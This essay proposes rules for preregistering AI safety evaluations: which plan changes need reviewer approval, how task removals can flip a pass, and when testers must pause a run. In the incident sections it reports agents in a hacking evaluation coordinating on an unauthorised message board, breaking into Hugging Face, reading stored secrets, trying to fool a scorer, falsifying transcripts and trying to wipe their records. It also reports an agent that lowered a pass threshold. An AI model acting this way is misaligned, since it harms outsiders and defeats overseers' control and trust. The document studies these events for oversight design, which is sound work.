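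It is harder in AI than in medicine to tell when results became known, because a developer can often run the whole test privately before registering the plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much this could matter with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from a strong human-like effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked almost any conclusion and reported only the runs that supported it.

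Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers fix the exact model version, prompts, token limits, grader and rules for excluding answers. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. An evaluation plan should likewise count pilot runs and tests of earlier checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) as results.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose similar commitments in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, developers should state which results would have changed their conclusion about risk, and whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. They can still change their interpretation later if they acknowledge it.

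*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes preregistration in a broader framework for reporting AI tests. It also reports that 96.5% of the model and benchmark results in its database lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, so readers usually can't tell when a setting has changed. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls for mandatory preregistration in AI research, while acknowledging that it can add stress and lengthen projects. These proposals mainly concern disclosure, while the sorting below also considers who has to agree to a change.

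As in trials, a pre-specified change needs no new approval if the plan states precisely enough what triggers the change and what the researchers will then do. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens if a model gets fewer than 20% of items right in a pilot, and switch to harder items from a backup set if it gets more than 90% right.

### The proposed sorting

The table applies these rules to 14 changes that the plan did not provide for.

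| Change | Before results | After results | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier pass rule | Approve first | New plan | The rule turns the score directly into the verdict |
| Dropped test | Approve first | Approve first, and publish any results from it | The claim loses part of its support |
| Removed tasks | Approve first | Approve first, after a check of every task | Removing solved tasks lowers the score |
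| New grader | Approve first | Approve first, and grade the same answers both ways | The same answers can get a different score |
| Weaker elicitation | Approve first | Approve first, and keep the stronger result | The model may look less capable than it is |
| Smaller computing budget | Approve first | Approve first, and keep the result from the larger budget | The model may run out of time on tasks it could solve |
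| Stronger elicitation | Notify | Notify, and report both results | It can reveal hidden ability, but makes comparison with earlier models harder |
| Different model checkpoint | Approve first | New plan | The earlier results describe a different model |
| Looser containment | Approve first | Approve first | Outsiders face more risk, whatever the score |
| Added test | Notify | Notify, and label it as a later addition | It adds evidence but can't replace a failed test |
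| New staff | Record, or notify if they grade answers or supervise containment | The same | Most staff can't affect the result or the risk |
| Later date | Record | Notify | Reviewers may have less time before release |
| Bug fix | Notify | Approve first if it could move the score | A fix restores the approved test, but people look harder for bugs after a bad score |
| Typing error | Record | Record | The meaning stays the same |

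Some entries depend on the details. An added test needs approval if it requires access to the open internet, and stronger elicitation needs approval if it gives the model a dangerous new tool. A missing "not" in a prompt changes the model's instructions, so it is more than a typing error.

An edit described as clarifying the grading instructions should be treated like a switch to a new grader. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had an AI model rewrite the parts of a grading guide on which five AI graders disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the graders came no closer to human experts, as far as the study could detect. A developer could honestly call such an edit a clarification, even though it could change the scores without making them more accurate.

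A developer can often test a new grader without running the model again, by applying the old and new graders to stored answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends using stored records in this way to re-audit a test after changes to its tasks, agents, software or scoring.

### Which changes need a new plan?

A developer should need a new plan when the old results no longer answer the question that the reviewers approved. A change to the main claim clearly requires one, because a test of whether a model can break into networks on its own doesn't show whether it can help a beginner do so. Replacing most of the tasks also creates a new test, even if the wording of the claim stays the same. Developers and reviewers could avoid the EU's confusion over new primary endpoints by listing in the plan the changes that require a new one.

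A new checkpoint may change only the model's name in the evaluation plan, but the developer would normally have to repeat every test. That seems excessive if the developer has only corrected how the model formats dates. The literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, offers a compromise. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes reopening only the affected parts of the argument and setting priorities by safety and the cost of new evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and similar systems, suggests targeted retests for minor changes and possibly a full evaluation for changes to core behaviour.

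Reviewers would have to decide in advance how far this flexibility extends. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case specify which model versions and uses it remains valid for and which events require a reassessment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a company, RobotCorp, whose safety case covers a system and its updates for three months. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each new version with the previous one.

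An evaluation plan could combine these ideas by letting the developer retest a lightly modified checkpoint on only 15 selected tasks within three months of the full test. If the results differed from those of the full test by more than a set amount, the developer would have to rerun the full test. The selected tasks could miss a new ability, so this shortcut should not cover further training in hacking or programming.

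Loosening the pass rule after seeing the results is a different problem, because the model and the test haven't changed. The developer may be right that 20% was too strict, but it should propose a new threshold for its next model, and the current model's verdict should stand.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, studied a similar delay. They looked for prompts and settings that made AI models report effects that did not exist, such as AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. When they tried the same settings on the next model to come out, the false result disappeared in about 73% of cases on each of two tasks. They also registered the experiment before the next eligible model existed. Six of the seven settings that had produced a false result on the previous model did not do so on the new one.

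This suggests that tuning a test to raise one model's score will often raise the next model's score less. The finding applies less well to lowering a threshold, which helps every later model. But if the developer has to set the threshold before the next model exists, it at least can't choose one to ensure that model passes.

### Bug fixes, better prompts and slow drift

Correcting a real error in an evaluation can change whether a model passes. METR (2026) estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR later corrected a mistake in its statistical model. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, the correction lowered the results of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. If a pass rule had required a time horizon below a set limit, the correction could have turned a fail into a pass without any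 change in what the model did.

After such a fix, the developer should run the old and new versions of the test on the same model and report both results. If the verdicts agree, the reviewers can approve the fix almost automatically. If the verdicts differ, the more cautious one should stand until the reviewers decide. The developer should make several attempts with each version, because a model's performance varies from run to run and one lucky run could look like an effect of the fix.

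Using a standard correction instead would be risky. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, reran two coding tests after closing routes by which models could look up answers, such as a software project's history. On SWE-bench Multilingual, this changed the score by under 1 point for the model Opus 4.6 but by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. A developer that based its correction on Opus 4.6 would have badly underestimated the effect for Opus 4.8 Max.

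Developers also need to find the cause of a strange result before they change anything. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes an AI agent that misread a fault as low capability and lowered a threshold from 80 to 60. The team later retracted the decision that followed, and now checks whether a run worked properly before reading the score. It treats the threshold as the last thing to change, and changes the grader only if outside evidence justifies it. These rules would suit evaluation plans too, since a new threshold can make almost any result look acceptable.

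Stronger elicitation makes a test better at finding danger but makes its results harder to compare with those of earlier models. Suppose last year's model solved 6 of 50 tasks with the old scaffold, and this year's solves 12 with a new one. The developer can't tell how much of the increase came from the model. If it also runs this year's model with the old scaffold and gets 8, it can attribute two of the extra tasks to the better model and four to the better scaffold, though chance may explain some of the difference. The pass rule should still use the 12, because people who misuse the model can use good scaffolds too.

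Small changes are harder to control because each may seem too trivial to need approval. If a developer cuts the time limit by 5% six times, the model ends up with 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of its original time. Trial sponsors have to keep a tally of such changes, but before the final verdict, an AI developer can rerun the plan exactly as the reviewers approved it and compare the result with the latest version's. The comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes, including any the developer forgot to record.

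### One disputed task out of 50

Suppose that a smaller version of the hacking test has 50 practice networks and a pass rule that allows for luck. The model passes only if the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is below 20%. This interval gives the range of long-run solve rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If the model solves *k* tasks out of *n*, the upper end is the rate *p* at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of solving *k* or fewer:

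Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasks out of *n*.

The model solves 5 of the 50 tasks. Its score is only 10%, but the model fails because the upper end of the interval is 21.8%. The developer then discovers that somebody had left the password for one of the five solved networks in a public file, so the model didn't need to break in. Without that task, the model has solved 4 of 49, the upper end falls to 19.6%, and the model passes.

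The developer is right about the password, but, as in the earlier dispute over six tasks, nobody has looked for faults in the tasks that the model failed. The verdict depends on how many impossible ones a full check would find:

| Tasks removed | Result | Upper end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 50 | 21.8% | Fail |
| The disputed task | 4 of 49 | 19.6% | Pass |
| The disputed task and 1 impossible task | 4 of 48 | 19.98% | Pass |
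| The disputed task and 2 impossible tasks | 4 of 47 | 20.4% | Fail |
| The disputed task and 9 impossible tasks | 4 of 40 | 23.7% | Fail |

The last row describes a realistic case. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check more than 34,000 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, 20.6% of those in tests of agents and tool use, and 42.2% of those in tests of safety and alignment. Removing faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 raised average scores by 9.9% and 9.6%, respectively.

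Under strict matching, the agent's automated checks found only two-thirds of the faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had fixed, and some of its other findings may have been false alarms. Still, the rise in scores suggests that faults more often make tasks too hard than too easy, so a developer that reports only a fault in a solved task probably has more faults to find.

The possible treatments would handle the removal as follows:

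- If a record is enough, the developer removes the task, notes the reason and publishes a pass. Readers see 4 out of 49 and may never learn that the model first failed.
- With a notice, the reviewers learn of the removal and can object, but the developer can release the model while they are still checking the other tasks.
- If the developer needs approval first, the original fail stands for the time being. The reviewers ask people who don't know which tasks the model solved to check all 50. If these people find only the password fault, or just one impossible task as well, the reviewers can accept the pass and publish both results.
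- If the plan already includes a rule for removing faulty tasks, such as agreement between two independent checkers who haven't seen the results, the developer can apply the rule without new approval. But it has to apply it to every task.
- A new plan would be excessive for one faulty task. It would be necessary if the developer accepted the result of 5 out of 50 and asked to raise the limit from 20% to 22%.

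The removal would not qualify as an emergency, because the disputed task puts nobody in danger.

Removing a task should require approval first unless the plan already has a removal rule. Suppose a model would solve exactly 20% of such tasks in the long run and should therefore fail. If its successes are independent, it has a 1.9% chance of solving four or fewer out of 50 and passing by luck. If the developer can always find a reason to remove one solved task, the model can pass with five successes, and the chance rises to 4.8%. If the developer can remove two, the chance is 10.3%. This can happen even when every fault is real, if the developer looks for faults only in tasks the model solved.

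The developer could also repair the network and let the model try the task again. If the model completes the task, the result is 5 out of 50 and the model fails the evaluation. If it doesn't, the result is 4 out of 50, the upper end of the confidence interval is 19.2%, and the model passes. The reviewers should set the number of attempts beforehand, because otherwise the developer could keep rerunning the task until the model doesn't complete it.

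The dispute would matter less with a larger test. If the model solved 10 tasks out of 100, the upper end would be 17.6%, and the model would pass without any tasks being removed. But the plan should set the number of tasks in advance, because adding 50 more only after the model fails gives it a second chance to pass by luck.

### Is approval too slow for AI releases?

A routine change to an EU trial can take 49 days to approve. An AI developer might release a model within weeks of testing it, so a similar wait could use up much of the developer's lead over competitors. The developer might then stop working with outside reviewers.

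Reviewers could instead have three working days to object, after which the change would count as approved. Under the UK's Route B, by contrast, a sponsor has to wait for a reply. Three days seems realistic for a new prompt or grader. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text for their standard, a safety team has two weeks to consider results before deciding, which would leave room for several such reviews. But they also point out that some past releases left only hours or days for this.

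Reviewers' silence should not count as approval for loosening containment or for removing tasks after the results are known. The plan should also give reviewers more time for large batches of changes, because it would be unfair to them if a developer could submit 30 on the last day.

Running both versions of an evaluation side by side during the review makes waiting even less of a problem, because only the choice of which result counts is delayed. Trials can rarely do this, since a patient who has taken a drug for 12 weeks can't return to the starting point and go through a different version of the trial. A tester can start a model fresh for each attempt, with no memory of the last one.

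Reruns can be cheap too. Han and Kim made 129,770 grading requests in about 24 hours, for $237. A test in which a model works for hours on each of 50 networks would cost far more, so reviewers may sometimes have to accept a rerun of a random sample of tasks. Rerunning also doesn't help when a change loosens containment, because the danger arises as soon as the new version runs.

### Would a fixed plan miss new capabilities?

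A plan written in January may omit a method of attack that researchers discover in March. If testers spend all their time following the plan, they could give a model a clean result while missing its most dangerous ability. This problem is more serious than in most drug trials because one model can do so many different things.

But a fixed plan can allow exploration. Vaccaro answers a similar objection about unexpected discoveries by asking researchers only to label unplanned findings as exploratory and then confirm them in a separate registered study. Under the proposed sorting, testers can add a test by giving notice, so they could try the new attack the day they learned of it.

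Evaluators should not, however, wait for a second study before acting on a dangerous finding. If a model breaks into a well-built practice network during an unplanned test, it has shown that it can do so at least once. Testers should check that it didn't use a leaked password or some other shortcut, but the result counts even if they didn't predict it. An unplanned test in which the model fails to break in is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have tried several tests and reported only that one. Evaluators can therefore reasonably use exploratory tests as evidence that a model is dangerous, but not to clear a model that the planned test found dangerous.

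Examining changed prompts and disputed tasks leaves reviewers less time to look for new dangers, and a detailed plan may encourage a developer to do only what it promised. The plan could reserve part of the testing budget, perhaps a fifth, for exploration that the reviewers direct.

### What if developers classify changes in their own favour?

The developer, like a drug sponsor, would usually classify its own changes and would gain from classifying them leniently. The MHRA expects sponsors to document why they chose one approval route over another, and says it may audit their use of the faster one.

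Han and Kim's study shows what a useful log could look like. They listed every change to their original plan, with its date and the stage the experiment had reached. Before the main evaluation, they replaced one AI grader that had failed a format check and raised another's output limit because its answers were being cut off. They also relaxed a rule for accepting graders after one narrowly failed it, then checked that no other past failure would have passed under the new rule. They disclosed this change in the log, so readers can disagree with it.

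Reviewers should also check a random sample of the changes that the developer recorded without sending to them, because a developer can leave things out of the log or give them harmless names. Suppose the log contains 50 such changes, and five should have gone to the reviewers. If they examine ten at random, they have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. If only one change was misclassified, the chance falls to 20%, and that change could have decided the verdict.

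Random checks therefore work better against habitual misclassification than against a single important case. Because most of an evaluation plan is software, reviewers can look for a single case by keeping a copy of the approved version and having a program list every difference from the version the developer finally used. Han and Kim sealed their plan with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but they kept the record themselves. Reviewers should hold the fingerprint of an evaluation plan so that the developer can't replace both the file and the fingerprint.

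The reviewers could then run the approved version on the model, or watch the developer do it. If the model fails the approved version but passes the final one, some change mattered, however the developer classified it. The plan should require the approved version's result to stand until the reviewers have examined the difference. A developer would then gain little by mislabelling a change, and one that made an honest mistake would lose only the time needed for the review.

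## When should an AI evaluator act first and report later?

A developer can wait for its reviewers to answer before removing a disputed task, but if a model has broken out of its test network, waiting gives it more time to do damage. An evaluation plan therefore needs an equivalent of the urgent safety measure in drug trials. That measure mostly protects trial participants, though, and AI evaluations usually don't have participants.

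### Who needs protection?

People outside an AI evaluation have the most to lose if it goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike clinical trial participants, the people at Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and did not know there was a test to guard against.

Staff are at risk too, because a model that escapes its test environment may reach its developer's own systems first. The test can also produce dangerous information. If a developer tests whether a model can help make a toxin, the records may contain a working recipe. Thieves could target the graders and reviewers who hold those records, and anyone could be hurt if the recipe spread.

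### A trigger for acting at once

Article 54 of the EU's trial law requires sponsors to act when an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk. An evaluation plan could adapt it like this:

*Anyone who runs or supervises the test must act at once if they have reason to suspect that continuing could seriously harm a person, or a system that is not part of the test.*

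This keeps the EU's duty to act but loosens one condition and drops another. It replaces "likely" with "reason to suspect", because pausing an evaluation normally wastes only time and computing power. It also doesn't require the danger to be "unexpected", because a developer that tests hacking skills should expect some models to try to escape and should still have to stop them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

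The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most its models could do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had begun communicating. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked.

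OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, with a shorter account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main events were:

- **Late May.** A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
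- **5 July.** After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of a shared internal service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day, OpenAI told the company that makes the software about the weakness.
- **7 July.** Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on a rebuilt service. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
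- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access on the 13th. It announced the intrusion on the 16th and reported it to law enforcement.
- **19 July.** At 12:03 UTC, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. Its responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.
- **20 July.** OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running. It told the public on the 21st.
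- **25 July.** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the damage.

Under the proposed trigger, the staff should have stopped the run on 27 June, because they had already linked the alert to agents that were using the shared service to communicate and move through the network. If the alarm had been false, they would have lost some testing time. The right decision was harder to see then than it is in hindsight, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The plan could list the systems and accounts that agents may use, so that an on-call engineer would only have to check whether an agent had gone beyond the list, without judging what it was trying to do.

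OpenAI acted first on 5 July, and restarting two days later was probably the bigger mistake. Its engineers had closed the weakness they knew about. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered, although others in the company had seen it in May and June. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

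The delay on 19 July lasted five hours and 34 minutes. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and gained control of more of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its most severe alerts. Staff on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to the 12:03 alert, the pause would have come at about 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

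When an agent has clearly left its permitted environment, it would be safer to pause first and use the 30 minutes to investigate. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several computer clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation, so they may do less well on an incident that looks different.

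### Leaks, compromised graders and launch dates

Leaked hazardous output also meets the trigger. Suppose the toxin recipe turns up in a folder that 200 contractors can open. The developer should close the folder at once, find out who has opened it and ask them to secure any copies. It needs to pause the test only if the software keeps saving new answers to that folder, since pausing would otherwise protect nobody.

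The notice needs more care than in a drug trial, where the sponsor can describe the danger in full. The developer should tell its reviewers what kind of information leaked and how many people could have seen it, but not the information itself. If it announces the leak publicly before securing the copies, people might go looking for them.

If the developer discovers that a model has found a way to make the automated grader mark wrong answers as correct, the scores are worthless, but this alone puts no outsider in danger. The developer still has good reason to pause a hacking test, because the test exposes outsiders to some risk and can't produce a valid result. The tampering may also be a sign of something worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a scorer, but they had misunderstood how it worked and were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version did not make.

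Pausing the test doesn't justify changing the pass rule, though. Once the test has stopped, the developer has time to ask its reviewers about a replacement grader. If the developer could lower the standard while everyone was dealing with the fault, it would have a reason to find faults in tests that were going badly.

An approaching launch date is not a hazard. If a test won't finish in time, the developer can delay the launch, though it may lose sales. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed one of its models because of the model's hacking ability and voluntarily told the US government. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Cutting a test short to meet a launch date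 takes that time away and can put outsiders in more danger.

A developer might reply that its new model fixes a dangerous flaw in the one people already use. That flaw could be a real hazard, but the developer can deal with it by restricting the old model while the test of the new one continues.

### What may the evaluator do without asking?

The power to act first needs limits, or developers could use it to avoid review. The plan could set five.

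In an emergency, the developer can take only protective steps, such as pausing a run, disconnecting a network, revoking credentials or locking away files. It can't use the emergency to change the tasks, the grader or the pass rule. Some steps would both reduce the danger and change the evaluation. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from that group. Suspending those tasks might have reduced the danger, since stuck agents tended to try riskier methods, but removing them would also have changed the score. The developer could suspend them at once and let the reviewers decide later how to count them.

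**The action should be limited to the hazard.** If one model has escaped, the developer shouldn't loosen or rewrite the tests of five others. It should have more freedom to pause those tests, because it may not yet know how far the problem extends. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July.

The developer should tell its reviewers about the protective step within 24 hours of taking it and send them a written account within seven days. It should warn any outsider in danger as soon as it can identify them.

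Reviewers should later check whether the danger was real and the response proportionate, but they shouldn't punish a reasonable false alarm. They should also look for similar cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally through independent researchers.

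The developer should need approval to restart the test, and should have to explain what happened, what it has changed and why the same thing won't happen again. On 7 July, a reviewer might have asked what the agents had been doing on the shared service, and somebody might then have mentioned the warning from May.

OpenAI set much stricter conditions after the second shutdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided whether to resume each kind of work separately. It required monitoring for training by trial and error and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. All cybersecurity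 work needed the strictest isolation. In late August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

These conditions seem sensible, but OpenAI set them and decided when it had met them, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's investigation did not cover the company's response or planned fixes, so it provides no outside check on either.

Short false alarms need an exception, like the "pause" that British regulators allow in drug trials. If the developer can show within 24 hours that a monitoring fault caused the alert and that no agent left its permitted environment, it could restart without approval and record the episode.

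### How soon must a company report an incident?

Existing AI rules already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to public authorities. For the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the limits for critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, while Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the overall range and the later deadlines. California's SB 53 has two limits of its own:

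| Rule | First notice | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Updates every 4 weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code, other serious incidents | Up to 15 days, depending on severity | The same |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | |
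| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | |
| Proposed evaluation plan | 24 hours after the protective step | Written account within 7 days, and approval before restarting |

The proposed limit is shorter mostly because the first notice has a different purpose. The reviewers need only know that a test has stopped, so that nobody restarts it without them, whereas a regulator needs enough information to decide whether to investigate.

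It also matters when the reporting period starts. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its own agents to the break-in, so it would easily have met a five-day limit counted from then. It would have missed the same limit counted from the break-in, which had happened nine days earlier. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it said it still didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

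A deadline that starts when a company recognises an incident never starts if nobody recognises it. A protective step is easier to date than recognition. If the 24 hours had started when OpenAI took the shared service offline on 5 July, its reviewers would have heard about the incident by the evening of 6 July, before the evaluations resumed. This would not have helped on 27 June, when staff took no protective step, so the trigger has to require action as well as allow it.

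It is also uncertain which incidents companies must report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for serious incidents unclear. Most of SB 53's categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that caused no physical injury might not qualify. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. An evaluation plan should use this definition too. The events of 5 July had not yet harmed Hugging Face, and that was the best time to tell an outsider about them.

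### Does stopping a test destroy the evidence?

A developer might object that engineers who shut a model down quickly lose the chance to find out what it was trying to do. The model's next step might reveal its aim, and restarting a virtual machine can erase the record of recent activity. If the engineers can't explain the danger, they may fail to prevent the next incident.

Much of this evidence can survive a shutdown. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. METR's team started work after the shutdown and still had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But somebody has to set up the record-keeping in advance. In a recital reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the EU Code recognise that information about an incident may be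 lost or overwritten by the time they notice it.

Letting the agents continue can also destroy evidence, because it gives them more chances to alter or erase their records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, apparently as small experiments. Other agents tried to force resets that would have wiped their recent records, though METR saw no sign that they succeeded during the period it studied.

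To save some of the data that a shutdown would lose, the developer should first cut the model's connections, then copy the logs and the state of its virtual machines, and only then shut the machines down. It should also keep the exact version of the model. If copying would delay the disconnection, the developer has to disconnect without waiting for the copy.

Keeping a model is not enough if investigators can't use it. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. METR couldn't question the model or run new experiments on it. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong complained about this limit, among others. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just attacked another company. But an evaluation plan could say in advance who may run a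 sealed copy, on computers with no outside connection, to investigate an incident.

Investigators could then let the copy attack an imitation of the outside network. The copy might behave differently the second time, particularly if it detected the imitation, so some evidence would still be lost. But collecting that evidence in July would have required letting the agents continue their attack on a real company.
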